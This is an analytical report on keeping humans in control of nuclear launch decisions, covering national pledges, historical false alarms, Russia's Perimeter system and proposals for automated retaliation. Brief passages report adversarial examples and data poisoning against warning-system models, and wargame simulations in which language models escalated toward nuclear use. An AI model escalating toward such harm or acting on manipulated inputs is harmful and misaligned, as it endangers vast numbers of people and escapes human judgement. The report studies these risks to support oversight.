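| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions; "positive human actions" in execution | 2022, reaffirmed 2025 and 2026; law for fiscal year 2025 | Policy, joint statements and law | Against |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times; human control and involvement in all critical actions | June and July 2022 | Policy and joint statement | Against |
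| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | July 2022, restated 2025 and 2026 | Joint statement, cited in national report | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | November 2024; November 2025 | Matching statement with the United States; policy paper | Abstained |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" | 2026 | Policy, in national report | Against |
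| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | February 2026 | Policy, in official statement | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on use; endorsed the Seoul wording | September 2024; later reply to a UN resolution | Summit document and official statement | Abstained |
| Israel | No known promise | – | Silence | Against |
| North Korea | No known promise | – | Silence on human control | Against |

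North Korea's silence is the more worrying of the two because a law it passed in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The law does not mention AI. "Automatically" could mean either that a machine would fire the missiles or that officers would follow orders the leadership had given in advance.

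### What the wordings leave open

Suppose a program merges satellite and radar data and calculates a 97% probability of attack. No officer looks at the underlying data. The president sees the figure, believes it and orders a launch. A human has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, so none of this breaks the Biden-Xi statement.

The case is harder to reconcile with the wording that Britain, France and the United States share, because judging whether an attack is real is surely critical to informing the president. But the governments have not published a list of critical actions, and "control and involvement" could describe very different jobs. It could cover an officer who compares the program's result with the raw radar tracks and one who only reads its summary aloud on the emergency conference call, though only the first has much chance of catching an error.

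The American phrase "in the loop" does not clarify what human control means for "informing" a nuclear decision. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if a weapon system requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. This fits a missile launch but not a program that sorts intelligence, because the program does not attack anything. To apply the phrase to "informing", officials would have to decide which outputs a person must approve and what the person must check before approving them.

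There is also a gap after the decision to strike. Vaddi imagines a president approving a strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the individual targets. He says no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today. If one did, officials could argue that the president's approval was enough, or that a human also had to approve each target. Section 1638 seems to require a "positive human action" from the people carrying out the order, but launching the weapons might meet that requirement.

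McGuire is firmest about keeping human control over the first use of nuclear weapons. Once they "start flying", he expects leaders to delegate decisions and thinks AI might even make some later decisions to use nuclear weapons. The administration's 2022 policy makes no such exception and promises a human in the loop "in all cases". McGuire would accept a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Still, it is troubling that an official who promoted the policy expects humans to lose some of their control once a nuclear war has begun.

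Some other promises are looser. In its November 2025 white paper, China said that humans should take "ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems should remain under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility is not the same as control, because a government can hold a commander responsible for something a machine did. Russia does not specify which steps a person must take as part of the "decisive role" it promises. India's promise covers "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which might include moving or arming them as well as firing them, but it does not mention the information behind those decisions. Pakistan said it supports meaningful human control and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but it accepted the more detailed language about informing and executing decisions only through the Seoul document.

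### Which promises bind anyone

No treaty obliges a nuclear-armed state to keep humans in control of nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions on this subject are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands". The Seoul blueprint and the 2022 working paper are political commitments. The Biden-Xi statement consists of a matching sentence in the two governments' accounts of the leaders' meeting. The nuclear ban treaty binds its parties, but they have already given up the right to own nuclear weapons.

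A public promise can sometimes bind a state without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it had announced this publicly and intended to be bound. A lawyer might try to apply this reasoning to a promise of human control, but would have to show that the government intended a legal obligation and exactly what it had promised. The second part would be harder than in the French case, because a promise to keep a human "involved" is much less clear than a promise to end atmospheric tests.

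Section 1638 has more legal weight within the United States because a president needs Congress to repeal a statute but not to replace a posture review. But Congress wrote the section as a statement of policy and used the word "should". Such statements guide officials and give members of Congress something to cite when they question a programme, though they do not normally create duties that a court will enforce.

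Governments could make their promises of human control more useful without a new treaty by agreeing on what those promises require of a warning officer or a software supplier. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice or enforce it.

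## Why do most experts want humans to keep the decision?

Experts in all P5 countries reject letting a machine make the launch decision, but not all for the same reason. Some trust human judgement more than software. Others think nobody could test the software properly, or that only a person can be held responsible for killing on such a scale. These differences matter for policy because if engineers could test the software properly, that would remove the objection about testing but not the one about responsibility.

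### Three false alarms

The most common argument is historical. Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and people have recognised the mistake in time.

On October 5, 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected strong echoes, and NORAD received a warning of a Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9%, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The echoes came from the rising moon. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but nobody had thought of the moon. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* notes that the station had begun operating only four days earlier, without the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified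 study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives a much calmer account, in which the system predicted no impact points and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), attack-simulation software used to test NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the fault could not be reproduced. Most retellings blame a technician who loaded a training tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting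 nothing. They judged the threat false in under six minutes, according to the memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Brown reported that nuclear forces did not go on higher alert.

A famous story about the November alarm is probably about a later one. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is said to have been a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third phone call, in the middle of the night, that the attack was not real. But the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and Kimball (2019) dates the phone calls to June 3, 1980. On that day a NORAD computer reported first 2 and then 200 submarine missiles because of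 a fault that the Pentagon traced to a 46-cent chip, and SAC crews started their bombers' engines. Engineers then changed the program so that it would recognise the error if it happened again. It did three days later, but the new code did not immediately identify it, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of September 26, 1983. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they saw no missiles in the satellite images. He told the command centre above his that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, did not believe that the United States would start one with five missiles,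 and knew that the system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for a launch, and the program that should have filtered it out had failed.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds it very unlikely that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war, although that is the popular version of the story. The computer had apparently already sent its alarm to the General Staff. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs, counts at least three levels of command above Petrov's that would have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning. At most, its leaders would have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

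### What the false alarms prove

In 1979 and 1983, people could check the alarms against other information. In 1979, SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the sensors, bypassing the faulty display, and in 1983 Petrov's crew had the satellite pictures. An officer who could see only NORAD's screen in 1979 would have had little basis for judging whether the alarm was real. The cases are therefore better evidence for the value of independent information than for the value of intuition.

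People also caused some of the alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact, according to Podvig. Brown praised the American system in 1979 for placing "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", but he also told Carter that it had made several errors, which caused him real concern. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers might have gone further if relations with Moscow had been worse that day, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles.

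A more basic problem is that these cases are a biased sample. If a leader had launched missiles because of a false alarm, there might be nobody left to study the mistake. The record also cannot show that people are good at telling real attacks from false alarms, because no officer has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have a perfect record, and so would a program that always displayed "no attack".

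The record so far is weak evidence even about false alarms. If there had been 20 serious ones, each with a 10% chance of a disastrous human error, the world would still have had about a one-in-eight chance of surviving them all.

The cases show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee. A computer with the power to launch would have needed protection against moonrise, stray test software and sunlit clouds before anyone knew that these could cause false alarms. The officers did not need to know about such faults in advance, because they could ask whether an attack made sense and whether other sensors agreed. This is a good reason not to let one program act alone, though it does not prove that people would outperform every future program.

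### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Petrov's first reason for doubt, that a surprise attack was unlikely, is also statistically sound. An example with invented numbers shows why. A warning system classifies 10,000 events a year, such as rocket tests, fires and odd reflections. It raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events and detects 99.9% of real attacks. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

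The system will raise a false alarm about once every ten years and a true one about once every thousand years, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

A warning system could add a second sensor with the same error rates and confirm an attack only if both sensors detect it. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same harmless event about once in a million years, and a confirmed alarm will be real about 99.9% of the time.

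In the final case, one AI model processes the data from both sensors, so the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first's errors. A false alarm then passes both sensors about once a century, ten times as often as a real attack, so a confirmed alarm is real only about 9% of the time.

| | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors with a shared AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 | 10,000 × (1/100,000)² = 0.000001 | 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 |
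| True alarms per year | 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 | 0.001 × 0.999² = 0.000998 | about 0.000998 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.000999 / 0.100999 = 1% | 0.000998 / 0.000999 = 99.9% | 0.000998 / 0.010998 = 9% |

The result depends mostly on the yearly chance of attack, which nobody knows, and on how often the sensors make the same mistake. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, as it might be during a long crisis, a single alarm would be real 9% of the time and a confirmed alarm from the shared model 50% of the time. If instead the second sensor repeated only one in 1,000 of the first's errors, a confirmed alarm would be real 91% of the time. The detection rate hardly matters. If it fell to 90%, a single alarm would still be real about 1% of the time.

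A confidence figure can therefore mislead even if the software has calculated it correctly. The 99.9% reported from Thule may have measured how closely the echoes matched those of an attack, rather than the probability of an attack, which also depends on how rare attacks are. A program could take that rarity into account, but someone would have to supply the number, and the right number changes with the political situation.

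The example shows that an automatic launch would be only as safe as the assumption that the sensors fail independently. The displays did not fail independently in 1979, when one fault put the same false attack on screens in several command centres. But the example doesn't show that a human should make the final decision, because a program could follow the rule "wait for a second sensor" as well as any officer.

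### Nuclear crises are too rare to learn from

Peter Singer, who writes about technology and war, points out in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. Messmer made the same point about crises between nuclear powers. There is data for detecting rockets, because states test missiles often. In 1966 and 1967 an experimental American network of radio transmitters and receivers detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, according to Wainstein and colleagues, so engineers could measure how often it missed one. Nobody can measure a program's ability to recognise the start of a nuclear war this way. Testers would need to try it on about 3,000 real attacks, with no misses, to be 95% confident that it missed fewer than one in 1,000.

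People have no experience of nuclear war either. No president has received warning of a real nuclear missile attack, and a program could practise on more simulated crises in a day than a military staff could in a career. But a simulation includes only what its designers thought of, and in 1960 nobody would have included the moon setting off a false alarm. Petrov could see that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, even without past nuclear attacks to compare it with, because he understood why a country would attack at all.

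Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, doubts that AI has this kind of understanding. He points to its difficulty with the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to block bots, and to ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its own reasoning. These examples are out of date, and a current language model can easily produce Petrov's argument, if only because its training data includes accounts of him. A better objection is that AI's most impressive results are in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people or other software can check the answer. But nobody can be sure that an assessment of an attack is right until the warheads land or fail to arrive.

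Nobody can test presidents or machines on real nuclear attacks, so nobody can show which would judge better. A government would need strong evidence that the machine is better before giving up a check it already has. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that the effect of AI on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of it. That is likely for everyday tasks such as sorting satellite images, but even thirty years of good performance in peacetime would reveal little about how a program would behave at the start of a nuclear war.

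### Opacity and deception

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, finds four weaknesses in current models: unreliability, vulnerability to cyberattack, goals that don't match human values, and the opacity of neural networks. She notes that engineers can make a model easier to interpret, but it then performs somewhat worse.

Human judgement is opaque too. Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", but he could also give reasons that others could check, such as the small number of missiles and the lack of visual confirmation. A superior could have asked the radar stations whether they saw anything. An officer can also check a neural network's output against other data, even if its reasoning is hidden. Opacity is therefore a strong objection to using AI where nobody has time for such a check, but a much weaker one where an analyst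 can spend an hour comparing the program's answer with the original image.

Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) describes "adversarial examples", inputs that an attacker designs so that a trained model reliably gets them wrong. Such an input might make a model mistake a harmless object for a missile, or a missile for something harmless. Researchers had not found a robust defence by 2019, and Singer still describes the problem as very challenging in 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American research and campaign group, also warns of data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that a model relies on (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

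Deception is an old problem. Wainstein and colleagues acknowledged that an enemy could spoof, black out or attack the 1960s radars, but thought that doing so might give away the attack. People can be fooled too, but they are less likely to be fooled all at once. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig recounts that staff at all but one recognised it as an error and ignored it. Thirty copies of one program would probably have made the same choice, right or wrong, and an attacker who found an input that fooled one copy could have fooled them all.

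This is an argument for variety more than for humans as such. Thirty different programs might also disagree, but if engineers trained them on similar data and tested them in the same simulations, they could still share an unnoticed weakness.

### Who would answer for the decision?

A nuclear strike on a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Many opponents of automation believe that only a person should make that choice, because only a person can understand what it means and be held accountable for it. The law of armed conflict also depends on human judgement. Besides banning attacks on civilians, it forbids an attack on a military target if commanders expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program could estimate the harm and the advantage, but someone still has to decide what counts as excessive. Kimball wants enforceable rules that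 guarantee accountability and democratic oversight as well as human control.

A sceptic could answer that accountability means little after a nuclear war, when there may be no court left to try anyone. A government that lets a machine decide is also still responsible for that choice. The most difficult objection is that if a machine were less likely than a human to start a war by mistake, few of the people it saved would have preferred to die by a human decision. *AI In The Line Of Fire* concedes that rapid AI analysis could in theory prevent rash human errors, but warns of profound ethical problems.

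One reason is that responsibility affects behaviour before a launch. An officer who may have to justify an order has a reason to question it, and former American officials expect command centre staff to refuse an illegal one. A program has no conscience, and no career or family to lose. Engineers could program it to refuse certain orders, but they would have to define those orders in advance.

This does not fully answer the objection about the victims. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should accept a machine that has proved safer, so their case against automation depends on the lack of proof. Those who think a person must always make this kind of decision will reject the machine however well it performs.

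### Time for second thoughts

Orlando's article "Salvific User Error" appeared in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian outlet RTVI, he draws on the Cold War strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue mainly that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. A state threatens retaliation to prevent a war. If a crisis begins anyway, each side needs time to discover that it has misread the other, send a message and back down. Orlando thinks an operator's doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable, even though they may look like defects. The "user error" of his title is an officer's departure from procedure that turns out to save lives.

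He also cites simulations in which language models tended to escalate, occasionally to nuclear use, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Saltini describes one with five models, in which one model's stated reason for moving towards nuclear war was a desire for peace. The simulations used older models in invented scenarios, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in a newer system built for the purpose.

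Orlando's account of Petrov is unreliable. As RTVI presents it, Petrov did not report the alarm, and his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had. Podvig's evidence contradicts both points. The real Soviet procedure supports the case for delay better than that account does, because planners had built a wait into the system so that the country's safety did not depend on one officer's composure. American bombers allowed a similar pause, since SAC could send them into the air on an ambiguous warning and then call them back, but a missile cannot be recalled.

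A delay before launch is useful only if somebody can use it to learn something new or change the decision. This answers the objection that a machine could also wait. Engineers could program an hour's delay into an automatic launch system, but if the system launches at the end of the hour regardless, a mistaken launch would still happen, only an hour later.

A second objection is that people often have too little time to reconsider. In October 1979 an Air Force system wrongly reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, later said that the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022)). Leaders also exchange messages too slowly to help a president who has three minutes to decide. After the alarm that November, Leonid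 Brezhnev's complaint to Carter went through on the 14th, five days later, and the Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

To secure the delay that Orlando values, a state would therefore have to keep a person in charge and also give up the option of launching before warheads land, or at least stop planning around it. Automation would still make things worse by removing any remaining chance to reassess. But hesitation is risky too, because a rival might attack if it expected a slow response, and a survey described in War on the Rocks found that automated nuclear threats were more credible. Orlando accepts that rivals may automate despite any ban, and that suspicion of automation could deter attackers.

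### Better warning is not a case for automatic launch

AI could also make mistaken launches less likely. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* argues that AI's skill at recognising patterns could help separate real attacks from false alarms, whereas a human operator may give in to stress and bias during a false alarm. The history of warning technology gives this argument some support. According to Wainstein and colleagues, early radars gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile flying over the North Pole, and the infrared satellites that followed were expected to give perhaps 27. The satellites also provided a second kind of evidence, which in 1979 helped to show that no attack was under way. PBS argues that warning systems have been more important for reassuring leaders in this way than for helping to fight a war.

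AI could add to these benefits if it reduced false alarms without making the sensors fail together. In the illustrative example above, an AI program that cut one sensor's false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that a single alarm was real from 1% to 9%. If the second sensor remained independent, a confirmed alarm would be real 99.99% of the time. But if both sensors used the same model and the second repeated one in ten of the first's false alarms, a confirmed alarm would be real only about 50% of the time, even if each sensor had a tenth as many false alarms as before. A confirmed alarm from two older sensors with independent errors would be far more reliable.

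All of these gains come before the decision to launch. Clearer information or an extra five minutes helps a president who is free to ask questions and wait. With a system that launches by itself, the extra minutes would help only if someone could intervene during them. The need for rapid analysis is a reason to automate the sorting of sensor data, and Saltini sees the greatest benefit in narrow tasks with human oversight and a backup. The same need is a reason to automate the launch only if the leaders might die or lose contact with their forces before they could respond, which is a different problem from false alarms.

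Even so, using AI in warning systems carries risks that the person making the final decision may not catch, partly because of automation bias. In his July 2026 remarks to the Nobel laureates' assembly near Rome, Kimball called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident. He quoted Admiral Correll of Strategic Command, who had told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. That is a stronger claim than officials had made a year earlier, but Correll was describing the analysis of large amounts of data, not launch decisions.

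Kimball wants "firebreaks", automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Like the Future of Life Institute, he wants an air gap between early-warning AI and launch authority. Under his proposals, nuclear-armed states would not use AI to choose targets for their war plans or to propose new ones during a nuclear war. They would also move away from prompt retaliation and report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

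The air gap follows directly from the history of false alarms, though people could still carry a false warning across it. The ban on AI in targeting needs a separate argument, which is much stronger for options drawn up during a crisis than for peacetime plans that people have time to review. Kimball also rejects nuclear deterrence as dangerous and unsustainable. A government that relies on deterrence will not accept that view, but it could still adopt the firebreaks, because a launch caused by a software error would defeat the purpose of its deterrent.

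## Could automating a launch ever make a state safer?

If only one leader can order nuclear retaliation, an enemy might start a war by killing that leader or cutting communications with the missiles. Strategists call this decapitation. Hundreds of weapons could survive the attack with no one authorized to fire them.

The best argument for automating a launch is that it could reduce the danger created by fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders. A leader who thinks he may be dead in fifteen minutes has a reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning, even if no enemy is attacking. If his forces could retaliate without him, he could wait to find out whether the alarm was real, and an enemy would gain much less by killing him. The Soviet Union built a system that came close to automating a launch.

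### How Perimeter works

Perimeter, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, is strictly a set of rockets that carry a launch order by radio. The nickname now covers the whole arrangement by which Soviet, and later Russian, forces could retaliate after losing their leaders. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, and Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describe roughly this sequence:

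1. Satellites and radars report an attack, or the leadership concludes in a crisis that one may be coming.
2. The supreme commander issues the preliminary command. He probably also authorises the command posts to retaliate if they lose contact with him.
3. The command posts wait for his order. If contact fails, their equipment must confirm the loss, and sensors must record nuclear explosions on national territory.
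4. If all these conditions hold, a central or reserve command post can issue the launch order with its own codes.
5. If the ordinary links are down, the post fires the command rockets. They broadcast the order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. Surviving silo missiles can launch without any action by their crews.

The rockets are the best-documented part of the system. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the first had relayed a launch order to the second, which took off from Kazakhstan towards Kamchatka. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

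Accounts of the fourth step conflict. Blair described a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else ran automatically. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the officers in the bunker were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply. People who have studied the system disagree about whether those officers would have stopped to think or just obeyed.

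Perimeter's designers considered an early plan in which leaders would have activated the system in a crisis, and the rockets would have launched unless someone sent a stop order in time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, planners rejected this because they might have been unable to stop the process. In 1985 a Communist Party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained in a document published on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had received too little attention. His complaint would make little sense if such a system had already been on duty.

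The evidence about the present is weaker. Victor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the system's upgrade, says it can run in an "automated" mode, with people, or an "automatic" one. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter had no automatic response, but now accepts that the capability existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not operate the system that way. The open literature also depends on a few informants. The book chapter says that almost no information is available and relies heavily on Blair's later work, so its agreement with that work is not independent confirmation.

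Russia almost certainly still has the system. In September 2026, journalists reported a huge expansion of Object 1335, a command post inside a mountain in the Urals, and concluded that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) cites a Russian colonel as saying that the facility entered combat duty in 2023. Podvig objects that the system was never switched off. His claim also contradicts Topychkanov's account of a 2011 decision to reactivate it. The 2023 date could refer to new equipment in a system that had been running all along. No public source establishes which mode Russia uses.

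### Buying time for the leaders

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, praised Perimeter because it would "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military" (quoted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*). Hoffman also thought it was meant to take pressure off ageing leaders rather than to deter the United States. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a leader who had issued the preliminary command did not have to rush the next decision.

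Reserve command posts could prevent a war by letting a leader wait out a false alarm. In an example with invented numbers, a state receives one convincing false alarm every 20 years. Its leader, afraid of losing his only chance to retaliate, would launch in response to one in 20 of these alarms, so the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 400. If he trusts the posts to retaliate after a real attack, he waits, and the alarm passes when no warheads land. The posts make the state safer as long as their own yearly risk of a mistaken launch is below 1 in 400.

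Nobody can measure either risk, but the argument is plausible because the system must detect nuclear explosions. Moonrise and sunlit clouds have caused false warnings of attack, but neither produces the ground shock of a nuclear blast. RAND, an American research organisation, still treats a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict with Russia. An accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb could also meet one of the conditions while a communications failure met another, although the system would still need the preliminary command.

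### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They quoted an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

They considered three other remedies first. The United States could make more of its missiles mobile so they would survive a strike, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles close enough to its rivals to push them towards arms control, which would fail if even one refused.

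Their fourth option was an AI-based command system. The president would decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack, and the software would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledged that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a program could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one had learned the board game Go. They also wrote that their main concern, whichever remedy the country chose, was that decision time was shrinking. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summarised the idea as giving AI control of the launch button. That describes the fourth option fairly but makes them sound more certain than they were.

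About five years later, the two men gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a stored response and itself authorise the launch. The outputs of several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before any data moved forward, and a person would step in if they did not.

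The peacetime sessions are the most attractive part of the plan. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision during a real attack. But a president could rehearse and record his preferences without automating the launch.

The Soviet design, Perimeter, is defensible because it requires nuclear explosions before anyone can retaliate without the leader. The American system's automatic mode lacks this requirement. It would respond to weapons that were still inbound, which would amount to launch on warning with no person involved.

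In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the threat as well as the solution. Hypersonic gliders are harder to track than ballistic missiles but slower over long distances, so they give leaders more warning time. O'Brien's description of the gliders weakens the claim that every new weapon shortens the time leaders have to decide, but cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast remain a serious threat to Washington, as they were throughout the later Cold War.

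O'Brien's stronger objection is that the data would be unreliable. The position of every stone in Go is certain, while in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to sensors and might destroy them early in the fighting. A program set to fire on patchy evidence could start a war by mistake. If its designers made it ignore missing or suspicious data, it might fail to respond to the surprise attack they built it for. He still wants AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the same Soviet ship at a nuclear storage port and later in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until the missile crisis was over.

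In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior American arms control official, defends autonomy in a narrower case. He expects few leaders to let AI decide to start a nuclear war and doubts that AI can manage deterrence. But once all-out nuclear war has begun, he sees some logic in letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible. He compares this with a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. A gun crew can see missiles approaching, but using AI in this way would require someone to judge that the war had passed the point where either side might stop. If they were wrong, the automated campaign could destroy the last chance of a ceasefire.

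### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president switch the system to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy he has done so, to make his threat more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the other side may expect a rational leader to back down.

Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window while the other watches, he can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Leaders can commit themselves in weaker ways, such as staking their reputation on a public promise or putting missiles on high alert, but somebody must still choose to fire. A program will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences, unless its designers tell it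 to take them into account.

Automating a launch adds least to deterrence when the threat is already credible. Few governments would bet that a country would do nothing after nuclear weapons had destroyed its cities. Automation would make more difference when the threat is hard to believe, for example when a state has seized a neighbour's territory and threatens nuclear war against anyone who comes to help. A tool meant to protect a state from a first strike could therefore be more useful to an aggressor than to a state defending itself.

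### The experiments on British politicians and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this aggressive use in *Delegating Destruction*. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin has threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically once early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

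The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose predictions to fit the results. They expected automation to make the threat more believable and respondents more willing to back down.

| Date and sample | Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO intervened | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation; 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, against 10.9% |
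| February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | In the same direction, but not statistically significant |
| October 2024, 117 members of parliament | About 39% with either threat | Support for defying the threat 9 points lower with automation |

The second study was a harder test because it left out the sentences stressing that a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The members of parliament also read this milder wording. Because there were so few of them, each judged both the computer version and the Putin version, in random order, while each member of the public saw only one.

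The politicians' answers only partly fit the theory, which holds that leaders back down from automated threats because those threats are more credible. The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

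Automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points in the first study, but it did not significantly change the politicians' estimates. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, it did not significantly increase the public's support for military spending compared with a human-controlled threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that automation did significantly increase this support compared with a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. An aggressor who announced an automated system might therefore frighten its rival into rearming.

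The surveys measure how credible respondents find a threat and whether they say they would back down. Respondents had no constituents in danger, no allies to speak with and no chance to question the intelligence. A real government would have to decide whether Russia was bluffing about having automated a launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) notes that no state is likely to prove such a claim by sharing the program's source code. The surveys also cannot show whether a leader would dare to switch on such a system, or how Americans or Poles would respond.

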